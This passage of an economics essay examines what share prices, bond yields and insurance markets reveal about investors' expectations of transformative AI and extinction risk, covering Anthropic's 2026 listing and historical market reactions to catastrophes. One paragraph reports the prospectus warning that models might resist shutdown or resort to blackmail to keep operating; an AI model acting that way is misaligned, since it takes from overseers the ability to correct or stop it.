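for each dollar of dividends today. The AI claim is worth about 6% more. If the investor valued money equally in every future, the difference would be only 2%, so most of it is the value of the insurance. The difference builds up over many years of dividends, and Chen reports that AI shares end up with roughly twice the price-dividend ratio of other shares.

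In this model, the possibility of extinction lowers the price of AI shares relative to others. If half of all singularities killed everyone, the 6% difference would shrink to about 3%, because AI shares insure investors against a singularity only if they survive it. The same AI premium could therefore reflect a small chance of a singularity that people always survive or a larger chance of one that often kills them.

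Chen admits to faults in the AI-generated part, including a proposition about investors blocking AI development that is wrong as written. The insurance mechanism is better supported because it comes from a 2012 paper by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas on how innovation displaces existing firms and workers.

Wachter and Wachter reach the opposite conclusion from Chen about risk. Investors in their model get richer in a boom, so they demand a higher return on shares that pay off then, whereas Chen's investors get poorer and accept a lower return. Which model fits better depends on whose trading sets the price. A wealthy family that already owns a lot of shares resembles Wachter and Wachter's investors, while an office worker with a retirement account resembles Chen's. Rich households own most shares, so workers buying shares as insurance against a boom are unlikely to explain the whole premium.

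### Speculative growth and the bubble explanation

High prices could also be a mistake. In Caballero's model of speculative growth, investors who overestimate the return on AI capital can push the economy into a richer state that correct prices would never have reached. The model also describes what happens to the prices. Investors see a noisy signal that AI capital earns an unusually high return, and they price shares as if that extra return will last for ever. As the evidence fails to confirm it, their belief fades according to

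belief after t years = initial belief / (1 + h × t)

where *h* measures how fast they learn. Suppose one group of investors starts by expecting four extra points of return and has an *h* of 0.5, while another expects three extra points and has an *h* of 0.1. The first group is more optimistic at the start, but after ten years it expects only about 0.7 extra points, while the second still expects 1.5. The longer optimism lasts, the more companies build, so stubborn optimism can succeed where greater but short-lived optimism fails.

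In Caballero's model, share prices fall back whether the boom succeeds or fails, because every stable state, rich or poor, has the same price for each unit of capital. A successful boom leaves the capital in place, but the investors who paid for it take a loss. High AI share prices would then be a wrong forecast of returns, even though the transformation investors hoped for arrived. The model shows that this is possible, but Caballero did not fit it to data, so it gives no probability that the present boom will succeed.

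If optimism about AI collapsed, the usefulness of what companies had built would depend on how long it lasted. Railway lines served for decades, but Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year, which leaves less than a third after four years. The chips would soon need replacing, although buildings and power connections would last longer.

The simplest explanation for high share prices is a plain bubble. Investors overestimate the technology, customers refuse to pay for more of it, and share prices fall, leaving nothing of lasting value. In Wachter and Wachter's model, losses on existing investments would be followed by missed debt payments and perhaps bankruptcies. A high price doesn't distinguish a bubble from speculative growth, because investors expect too much in both cases. Telling them apart requires later evidence, such as whether companies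 keep using the data centres after their owners' shares have fallen.

### Companies whose workers do what AI can do

Most companies affected by AI don't sell it, and their share prices offer another kind of evidence. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang ranked American listed companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could do or assist with. After the release of ChatGPT, a portfolio of the most exposed companies earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than a portfolio of the least exposed, though results varied widely between and within industries.

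This suggests that investors expected many employers to keep some of the savings from AI as profit. The comparison also removes anything that affects all shares equally, including interest rates and the fear of sudden extinction. But it measures the reaction to one event, when forecasts were much less dramatic than in late 2026. Companies that save on wages can also gain value from ordinary automation, so the result is not evidence that investors expected explosive growth.

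### Anthropic's listing

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, investors could for the first time buy publicly traded shares in a company that had warned in its prospectus that its technology might threaten humanity. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17.

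The price soon fell below $83, to a low of $73.85. By 4 December it had closed at $126, according to the International Business Times' *Is It a Good Time to Buy Anthropic Stock Now?*, which put the company's market value at $1.6 to $1.7 trillion. The price had risen about 70% from its low in less than three weeks.

Nothing in those weeks justified raising the probability of transformative AI by nearly that much. The reported causes were Nasdaq's announcement that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, which obliges index funds to buy the shares, and recommendations from several banks. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* put the shares available for trading at only 8.5% of the total and cited a JPMorgan estimate that index funds would buy $12.7 billion worth. That is about 9% of the shares then available. Up to 303 million more could come onto the market on 15 December, when the first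 restrictions on sales by existing shareholders end. As with Palm in 2000, a price can move far from value when few shares are available to trade.

Anthropic's share price can also make sense without transformative AI. The company was worth $1.62 trillion at the close on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). For investors to earn 10% a year without dividends, it would have to be worth about $4.2 trillion in ten years. If mature companies sell for 20 times their profits and Anthropic keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need revenue of about $840 billion a year. That would make it one of the largest companies in history, but its revenue would still be less than 1% of today's world output.

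Such growth is a lot to expect, but it isn't absurd given recent numbers. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, twelve times its level a year earlier, and that the bank Canaccord expected $224.5 billion for 2028. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. It reported a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, but this came mostly from accounting. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, so when the company became more valuable, it had to record a larger debt to the holders.

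### What the prospectus warned of

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts about 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it listed.

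Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that advanced AI systems developed without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep operating, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic said that because it uses its models to help build new ones, flaws could pass from one generation to the next, and new models could arrive faster than staff could test them.

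Shareholders would have little power to change course. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, reported a further warning that voting shareholders may struggle to replace directors and managers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Securities law requires a company to disclose what could go wrong, and lawyers have reason to list too much because investors can sue over an omitted risk. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the control of AI systems mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Buyers could find stronger warnings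 elsewhere. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger, and a colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

### What a buyer who believed the warnings would pay

A hypothetical buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic succeeds and is worth $420 a share in today's money, and a 70% chance that it ends up worthless. The shares are worth 0.3 × 420 = $126 to this buyer, the same as the closing price on 4 December. The table shows the most the buyer would pay after coming to believe one of the warnings, if the alternative were a safe long-term bond whose price doesn't reflect the risk. Risk aversion is 3, and all the figures are invented.

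| What the buyer believes | Highest price |
|---|---|
| None of the warnings | $126 |
| 10% chance of extinction, equally likely whether or not Anthropic succeeds | $126 |
| 10% chance of extinction, only in futures where Anthropic succeeds | $93 |
| 10% chance of a disaster that makes Anthropic worthless and cuts the buyer's consumption by 30% | $95 |
| If Anthropic succeeds, a 50% chance that the government takes the gains | $63 |
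| If Anthropic succeeds, AI cuts the buyer's consumption by 25% | $212 |

In the second row, the risk cancels out because extinction destroys the bond too. The price is lower in the third row because a third of the futures in which Anthropic succeeds now end in extinction, while the bond loses only a tenth of its value. A survivable disaster lowers the price by nearly as much, because the bond still pays and the buyer needs the money badly. The last row shows Chen's insurance motive, which would lead a buyer who fears AI to pay more than one who doesn't.

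The less dramatic warnings, about accidents, regulation and the loss of customers, should therefore worry an ordinary shareholder most. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" would mean for Anthropic's ability to grow.

Professional analysts' valuations of the shares differ by more than most rows of the table do. Their price targets range from $90 to $300, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. An analyst at the investment bank Baird, who recommended buying, called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Given a suitable view of the company's chances, a buyer at $126 could hold almost any combination of the beliefs in the table.

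A buyer who would otherwise spend the money now, rather than buy a bond, should pay less in the second row too. With a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, a share otherwise worth $126 is worth about $113 to that buyer. The price rose by 37% in the week to 4 December, so nobody watching it could have noticed a discount of that size.

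## How markets have priced past catastrophes and present AI fears

Anyone who treats calm markets as evidence against an AI catastrophe assumes that investors notice disasters before they happen. The historical record is mixed. Investors have worked out secrets that governments were trying to keep, and they have also traded as usual until a few days before a world war.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

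In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know which metal went into the new hydrogen bomb, but RAND's engineers weren't allowed to tell the economists. So he looked up which companies produced the likely candidates (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and compared their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America stood out, and the bomb did use lithium. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", which RAND told him to withdraw.

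In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) reconstructed the lost study from share prices in old newspapers. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 by the last trading day before 1 March 1954, when the United States tested its first lithium-fuelled hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. They were at $13.125 three weeks after the test and $28.75 at the end of 1954, a gain of 461% in a year. The other three metal producers gained between 61% and 64%, and the Dow Jones index gained 43%.

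The public knew very little at the time. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into the bomb, but the New York Times did not report until 14 March 1954 that the new explosion was a hydrogen bomb. By then the shares had risen to about $11.

The evidence is weaker than the anecdote suggests. Alchian recalled that the price rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and that he wrote the memo in January. In Newhard's data, the price never fell below $3.50 in 1953 and did not reach $13 until March. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) formally analyzed the late-1953 prices and found that the shares began to earn unusually high returns in mid-November, but the result was no longer significant at the 5% level when Struby ended the comparison period in June instead of July. When he added data from after the bomb tests to the comparison, the returns were mostly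 insignificant until the end of March 1954.

On 30 November 1953 the company also reported that revenue per share for the first three quarters was eight times the previous year's. Some of this revenue may have come from the bomb programme, since the Atomic Energy Commission had agreed in 1951 to begin producing lithium for possible use in the weapon. Investors could therefore have bid up the shares because sales were growing, without knowing anything about bombs. The higher price was reasonable either way, because sales doubled in 1955 and again in 1956.

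### The Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. Four large listed companies had built or serviced the main parts of the shuttle system. Maloney and Mulherin (2003) followed the four companies' share prices through the day in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*.

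| Company | Share of sales to NASA | Change by noon | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol (booster rockets) | 18.2% | trading halted | −11.9% |
| Lockheed (ground support) | 8.5% | −5.8% | −2.1% |
| Martin Marietta (fuel tank) | 11.0% | −3.2% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell (shuttle and main engines) | 11.9% | −5.8% | −2.5% |

At 11:52 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sellers far outnumbered buyers. The other three companies fell sharply and then recovered much of the loss, while Morton Thiokol kept falling after trading resumed. The next day's New York Times reported that no one yet had any idea of the cause. In June a presidential commission blamed seals in Morton Thiokol's booster rockets that had stiffened in the cold.

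Morton Thiokol sold more to NASA than the other shuttle contractors, so it had more to lose if the shuttle programme stopped. But Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. The company's value dropped by about $200 million, and they estimated its later losses from the accident at about the same amount. This match is uncertain because $150 million of those losses is their guess at the profit from a contract the company chose not to bid for.

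Several people knew about the problem with the seals. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had recommended postponing the launch that morning, and a few months earlier the company had asked a meeting of automotive engineers for help. Maloney and Mulherin could not find out whether any of these people traded, and no one appears to have made large profits. Professional analysts did not see the problem, and several brokerages told clients afterwards that the fall was an overreaction.

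The shares rose over the three months before the launch, and on 27 January one firm's analysts were strongly recommending them. Careful investors could still have priced them this way. If they had known of a 1% chance that the boosters would destroy the shuttle, and that the company would then lose 12% of its value, the right discount would have been 0.12%. The share price typically moved by fifteen times that in a day.

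### Government bonds before August 1914

Investors before the First World War had plenty of warning that a European war would be ruinous. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005) quotes an 1885 analysis in The Economist that predicted a stock exchange crisis, a rush for gold at the Bank of England and heavy losses on European government bonds. The Economist wrote that war could mean "little else than bankruptcy, possibly accompanied by revolution" for Russia. In 1899 the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch estimated that war would immediately send securities down by 25% to 50%.

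Bond prices barely moved as the First World War approached. A Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian throne, on 28 June 1914. Ferguson's *Earning from History?* (2008) collects the weekly yields on the great powers' bonds.

| Government | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
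| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Four weeks after the assassination, only Austria's yield had risen by more than a tenth of a point. The earliest English-language report Ferguson found linking the crisis to financial trouble appeared on page 19 of The Times on 22 July. In the last week of July, the British yield rose by 0.22 points, which cut the price of the bonds by about 6%. Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July and those of London and New York on 31 July. London did not reopen until January 1915. Records of trades made in the street, outside the exchanges, show that by the end of 1914 British government bonds had lost 9.3%, French ones 13.2% and Russian ones 8.8%.

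Investors' calm in June 1914 was more reasonable than it looks now. If they had seen a 10% chance of a war that would cost British bondholders 9%, the bonds should have been about 1% cheaper, raising their yield by only 0.03 percentage points. Even Bloch's forecast would have justified only an extra 0.1 to 0.2 points. The British yield had risen by more than one percentage point since 1897, so bond prices might have included a war premium that nobody could detect.

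The prices of Russian bonds are harder to defend. In July 1914 they yielded 0.8 percentage points more than British bonds, which would compensate investors for a roughly 0.8% chance each year of losing everything. Five months into the war, investors holding Russian bonds had still lost less than 10%. Revolution came in 1917, and the new government repudiated the debt in 1918, as The Economist had more or less predicted.

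Economic historians disagree about why investors had become so relaxed. *Political risk and the international bond market* (Ferguson, 2006) finds that political events moved bond prices in London much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Ferguson thinks easy money lulled investors into a false sense of security. Another possibility is that lending had become safer. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that better economic fundamentals explain much of the fall in poorer countries' borrowing costs, though an important part remains unexplained, and examines whether stronger protection for creditors accounts for the rest.

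Investors' experience of war may also matter. Ferguson argues that investors who had lived through 1914 did prepare for war in the late 1930s, but that a world war stops affecting behaviour after about twenty-five years. Before 1914, the last war among all the great powers had ended in 1815.

### Shares in the Cuban missile crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) reports that the S&P 500 fell by 2.67% the next day. Canadian shares fell by 1.78% that day, and Mexican shares rose. The S&P 500 had fallen further, by 6.68%, on 28 May that year, in a crash that no one has convincingly explained. A Financial Times journalist put the total fall in American shares during the missile crisis at about 7%. Investors had recovered most of that by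 the time the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the public knew about the missiles and the naval blockade, but not that the US government was preparing to invade Cuba or that Soviet forces there had tactical nuclear weapons, which American intelligence had also missed. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. If investors had agreed with him and expected a war to destroy everything, shares would have been worth at least a third less to anyone who preferred to spend the money before a war.

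Burdekin and Siklos looked for a larger effect than the daily figures suggest. In one of their models, the crisis lowered American returns by nearly 0.4 percentage points a day, or about 3.4% over the nine trading days between 16 and 28 October. They also found that uncertainty lowered returns most on the worst 1% of days. That result is fragile because their American sample has only 559 days, so the worst 1% is five or six days, most of them months before the crisis.

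They suggest that shares fell so little because investors had lived with the threat of nuclear war for years and nobody could hedge against it. Someone who bet on a market collapse would have won only in a war that killed them. The other way to act on a fear of extinction is to spend the money first, but few people could have spent their savings in two weeks.

Investors also reacted mildly to national catastrophes. Burdekin and Siklos cite a study of France and Poland by Jedrzej Bialkowski and Ehud Ronn, which found that the main share indexes fell by less than 25% from their peaks as the two countries faced conquest by Germany. Both countries were conquered, so those prices were too high. Shares rose strongly after the Cuban missile crisis ended without war, but that doesn't prove that prices during the crisis were right, because investors may have underestimated the risk and been lucky.

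### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

If fear of extinction affects how much people save, it should also affect interest rates, even when share prices are stable. The economist Joel Slemrod tested the link between fear and saving in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986). He measured fear by the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the clock was closer to midnight. In 1990 Slemrod compared rich countries and found that the private saving rate was about four percentage points lower for every additional ten percentage points of the population who thought a world war was likely.

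That would be a very large effect, but there are reasons to doubt it. The clock had only twelve settings between 1947 and 1984, so the American study had few changes in fear to work with. The clock also measures the opinions of a magazine's editors and advisers, not those of savers. It stood at seven minutes to midnight when the missile crisis began and did not move until 1963, when the editors moved it back to twelve minutes, so the crisis does not appear in the data.

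The comparison between countries is weak for a different reason. Countries differ in their pensions, taxes and age structure, all of which affect saving, and about twenty countries are too few to separate these influences. The surveys of individual Americans don't settle the matter either, since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gave two opposite accounts of them.

The missile crisis did change some behaviour. According to Burdekin and Siklos, a study by Paul Raschky and Liang Choon Wang found that births rose nine months later in American states closer to Cuba, by nearly 0.2 per thousand women in Florida. Raschky and Wang thought people facing a high risk of death cared less about the future. But the effect is tiny, and it is not evidence of how much people saved.

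### The weeks before the crash of February 2020

China locked down the city of Wuhan on 23 January 2020 because of a new coronavirus, and soon extended the restrictions to most of a province of nearly 60 million people. China had reported about 75,000 cases by 19 February, the day the S&P 500 closed at a record high. The index lost more than 11% in the last week of February, after outbreaks in Italy and South Korea, and by 23 March it had fallen 34% from its peak.

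COVID-19 case numbers were public in mid-February 2020, and some people who read them concluded that a pandemic was likely. Investors who put the chance at even 20%, and expected shares to fall by a third if it happened, should have paid about 7% less for shares than if they had expected no pandemic, but share prices were about 5% higher than at the start of the year.

Bond investors seem to have been more worried. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds had fallen from 1.9% at the start of the year to about 1.6%, as it should when investors fear a survivable disaster. Shareholders had a reason for optimism, because earlier outbreaks such as SARS in 2003 had done little damage to rich economies. The S&P 500 set a new record in August 2020, so the March price may have been as wrong as the February one.

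This is probably the clearest of these cases of investors ignoring public evidence about an exponentially growing danger, but the mistake lasted only weeks. If markets have ignored AI risk since 2022, that error has lasted for years, with far more people paying attention.

### Why some inferences are easier than others

Investors did best when they had to choose among a few candidates. The shuttle had already exploded, four companies were the main suspects, and the one at fault would lose far more than the others. Investors who sold its shares could expect an official answer within months. The lithium case was similar, although the answer came more slowly.

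Other research also finds that investors discriminate between companies. In a study that Burdekin and Siklos review, investors distinguished between airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by how much cash each had to survive the drop in air travel. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, electricity companies with nuclear plants lost much more value than those without.

Investors have none of this help before an unprecedented event. In June 1914 they had no similar war to learn from and could not tell when the next crisis would lead to war, and anyone who had sold bonds during the earlier scares over Morocco and the Balkans had lost money. The correct discount for a small chance of disaster is also small, so prices would have fallen only slightly even if investors had judged the chance correctly.

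Investors are well placed to judge which companies will gain from a new AI model, because they will see the sales figures in a few months. They get no comparable feedback about the chance that AI will kill everyone. The record therefore gives us more reason to trust the relative prices of AI companies than to trust prices as a measure of extinction risk.

The 2020 crash is a reason not to treat these as separate abilities. Stock investors reacted late, even though pandemics had precedents and new information arrived every day.

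### The cases we never see

The historical record makes investors' calm look wiser than it was, because it leaves out the worst catastrophes. We can study only markets that survived long enough for someone to record their history. If the missile crisis were replayed 300 times with a one-in-three chance of a war that killed everyone, historians in about 200 of the replays would look back at a fall of 2.67% and think that investors had been sensible, while in the other 100 nobody would be left to study the market.

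Less extreme disasters also leave gaps in the price data. The exchanges closed in 1914 just as their prices would have been most informative. Russian exchanges closed for good after the revolution, and a study of only the markets open today would leave them out.

Another kind of selection favours the market's successes. People repeat the stories of Alchian and Challenger because the answer was surprising and correct. Each case had four candidates, so random guesses would get both right one time in sixteen. Morton Thiokol's fall was too large to be an accident, but nobody has counted how often share prices have pointed to the wrong company after a disaster. A less selective sample gives less striking results. One study that Burdekin and Siklos cite examined ten major shocks, including the Chernobyl accident and the 1990 Gulf War, and found that only three produced significant negative reactions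 across all the markets it covered.

We also tend to forget the alarms that markets were right to ignore. In the years after 2001, several experts warned of nuclear terrorism. Ferguson's 2008 paper reports that Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. The security scholar Matthew Bunn put the chance of nuclear terrorism at 29% over ten years. Share prices still boomed almost everywhere between 2002 and 2007. No such explosion happened in the following decade. The chance of that was only 11% by Garwin's estimate but 71% by Bunn's, so investors who dismissed Garwin's figure look well justified, while those who dismissed Bunn's may just have been lucky.

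### The warnings of September 2026

The most direct test of how investors respond to fears of an AI catastrophe came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who left before receiving equity in the company, wrote that the people leading AI development believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance of extinction above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a letter calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported it.

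The market as a whole hardly reacted. *Could AI Safety Fears Slow the Progress of Wall Street’s Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior, reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.48% and the Nasdaq Composite 0.56% after the weekend of the warnings. These figures are only a rough guide, because the article doesn't date every price move and relies on the marketing chief of a brokerage firm for its commentary.

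| Shares | Reported change |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | as much as −6% |
| Arm | −10% |
| Micron | −5% |
| AMD | −4% |
| Nvidia | −3% |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | more than +12% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | more than +15% |

A fund that tracks the seven largest technology companies, including the main cloud providers, was still about 2% higher than at the start of September.

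A change of 0.48% is well within an ordinary day's movement. Even if fear of extinction caused the whole fall, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade by only about half a percentage point. If they had gone from seeing no risk to seeing a 10% chance within a decade, and none after that, the S&P 500 should have fallen by about 9.5%, because most of its value comes from dividends more than ten years away.

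Investors might have ignored the warnings for a good reason. The leaders of several AI companies had been saying since 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and Coxon's resignation gave outsiders no new technical evidence. It was a costly signal, though, because Coxon gave up equity in a company that was planning to go public. But investors who thought the idea of AI causing extinction was absurd would have reacted the same way.

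### Fear of regulation and fear of catastrophe

The larger moves in individual industries make more sense as a response to politics. Daily Excelsior attributes the fall in chip shares to worries that tighter rules would reduce demand. The size of the fall is easy to explain this way, since a 20% chance of restrictions that would cut chipmakers' future profits by 30% would lower their share prices by 6%.

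The different fears should affect prices in different ways.

| What investors come to fear | Chipmakers | Cybersecurity companies | Long-term government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | fall | little change | rise, if investors expect slower growth |
| More AI-assisted hacking | little change | rise | little change |
| Sudden extinction | fall | fall | fall |

In September chip shares fell and cybersecurity shares rose, which fits a mixture of the first two fears. Cloud companies may have held up because a slower race would let them spend less on data centres while keeping their customers. A bond market reaction would help test the last row, but one week's change in yields could also come from a central banker's speech or a new inflation estimate.

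According to the Hindustan Times, concerns about AI-enabled hacking had helped the share price of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, more than double in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast earnings for the next year. For a buyer at that price to earn 10% a year and end up with a share worth 30 times earnings, profits would have to grow by about a third every year for ten years. Because nearly all of the share's value depends on profits in the distant future, a growing fear of extinction should hit it especially hard, but it rose by 15%.

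The rise shows that investors reacted quickly to dangers from AI. They bought the companies that would profit from an AI threat people could survive. Choosing those companies meant estimating next year's sales, a problem much like working out who made the shuttle's boosters. The rise doesn't show that investors consider extinction impossible, since a large increase in expected hacking could outweigh a small increase in fear of extinction.

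The political response may also have limited the damage to chip shares. President Trump had called fears about AI safety a "hoax", so investors had little reason to expect strict federal rules soon, whatever lab heads were asking for.

### What insurers will not cover

Insurers have often refused to cover AI risks rather than price them. The Hindustan Times column reports that Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released a template in 2026 that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude such risks. Even ordinary physical damage to data centres is hard to insure. A few startups are trying to fill the gap, but they are tiny compared with the possible losses.

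According to the column, insurers refuse to sell cover because they have too little evidence to calculate the odds of a disaster. Their refusal doesn't mean that they think one is likely. Another problem is that many customers use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, it will pay out about $100 million a year, and rarely more than $130 million. If a single faulty AI model causes all of them, it will usually pay nothing, but one year in a hundred it will owe $10 billion. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but only a very large company could survive a $10 billion loss. Terrorism poses a similar risk, and after the attacks of September 2001 many insurers stopped covering it until the US government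 agreed to share the losses.

In 1914 insurers reacted earlier than most investors did. Ferguson describes a rise in the cost of shipping insurance, after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, as the earliest symptom of the financial crisis. The AI exclusions are a sign that insurers expect costly accidents and lawsuits in a world that carries on, so they aren't a similar early warning of extinction. An insurer that feared only extinction would have no reason to exclude AI damage from its policies, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

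## Why informed traders may leave a wrong price in place

A trader who spots a wrong price can choose not to trade on it, just as an insurer can refuse to cover a risk it can't judge. If enough traders make that choice, the price stays wrong.

Traders normally correct a wrong price because they can profit from doing so. If a share worth $100 sells for $80, an informed trader buys it, which pushes the price up a little. Other buyers follow, the price approaches $100, and the trader sells at a profit. For this to work, someone has to notice the error, have enough money to move the price, hold the share until others agree, and have a use for the profit. Each of these conditions may fail when the error concerns transformative AI.

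### Clients and lenders who leave too early

Economists call this kind of trading arbitrage. In the textbook version, a trader buys an asset in one market and sells the same asset for more in another, without capital or risk. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show that even a simple real trade needs capital and carries risk. Suppose a contract to deliver German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt has to deposit 6,500 marks and gains 5,000 when the prices meet. But if the Frankfurt price first climbs to 250,000, the trader must immediately pay the Frankfurt exchange 5,000 marks. A trader who can't raise the money has to close the trade at a loss, even though the prices will eventually meet.

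The specialists who understand such trades mostly invest other people's money. Their clients can't follow the strategy, so they judge it by its results. When a wrong price gets worse, the fund loses money, and the clients can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. They reasonably withdraw some money, but they do so just when the trade offers the highest return.

Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example, scaled here to an asset worth $100. Pessimistic traders alone would price it at $70. Specialist funds have $20 to invest, and their buying raises the price to $90. Then the other traders become more pessimistic, and without the funds the price would be $60. If the funds could still invest $20, they would keep it at $80. But they have lost 15% on their earlier purchases, and their clients withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. The funds have only $16.36 left, and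 the price falls to $76.36. They sell about 4% of their holdings even though the gain from a return to $100 is now 31%, up from 11% when they bought.

Something similar happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many funds that look for cheap shares bought them as they fell, lost most of their clients' money as prices kept falling, and had to sell. The shares then did very well, but many of the funds did not last long enough to benefit.

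Shleifer and Vishny accept that some funds can keep a position while it loses money. Clients are more patient with a manager who has a long record, and some contracts lock their money in for a year or more. Outsiders may also buy when specialists have to sell, although few have the experience to do so. Shleifer and Vishny think their argument applies better to new and hard-to-understand opportunities than to familiar ones. A bet on an AI forecast is both new and hard to understand.

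Lenders can force a sale faster than clients can. Suppose a fund has $100 from clients and borrows $200 to hold $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 20%, the clients' stake shrinks to $40. If the lenders require that stake to be at least a third of the holdings, the fund can keep only $120 of shares and must sell the other half. If the shares then return to their starting price, the clients have only $70, a 30% loss.

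The best-known fund built on forecasts of rapid AI progress ran into this problem in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Situational Awareness in 2024 and borrowed to buy companies that supply chips, data centres and power. The fund reported a 439% return for the first half of 2026. Then AI shares fell, banks that had lent against its holdings pressured it, and it sold its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*. The sale came just before some of the shares recovered, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Aschenbrenner told investors that "the fund itself should never have been at risk." It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to IBTimes UK's *AI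 Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026).

The forced sale matches Shleifer and Vishny's account, but it is only an example of a wrong price persisting if the shares were too cheap in July, which is hard to show. By the end of September the fund had bought into several smaller AI infrastructure companies, and some fell steeply in October. The largest holding, SharonAI, lost 58% that month, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). Citadel may have bought underpriced shares in July, or Aschenbrenner may have overpaid.

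Informed traders face a danger that J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann named "noise-trader risk" in 1990. Noise traders buy and sell on moods or mistaken beliefs. In the model, two assets pay exactly the same certain dividend, but noise traders misjudge the future price of one of them. Informed traders know what that asset will pay, but they will have to sell it before long, at a price that depends on the noise traders' mood at the time. So they take only small positions, and the two prices can stay different. Noise traders can even earn more on average than informed traders, because they hold more of the risk that their own moods create.

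A price that is wrong about AI could get worse in the same way. The 30-year real rate rose from 2.48% in October 2023 to 3.19% by November 2026, so someone who bet on a rise was right in the end. But the rate first fell to 1.93%, and a bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds would have lost roughly 11% in eleven months.

### A correct bet that takes too long

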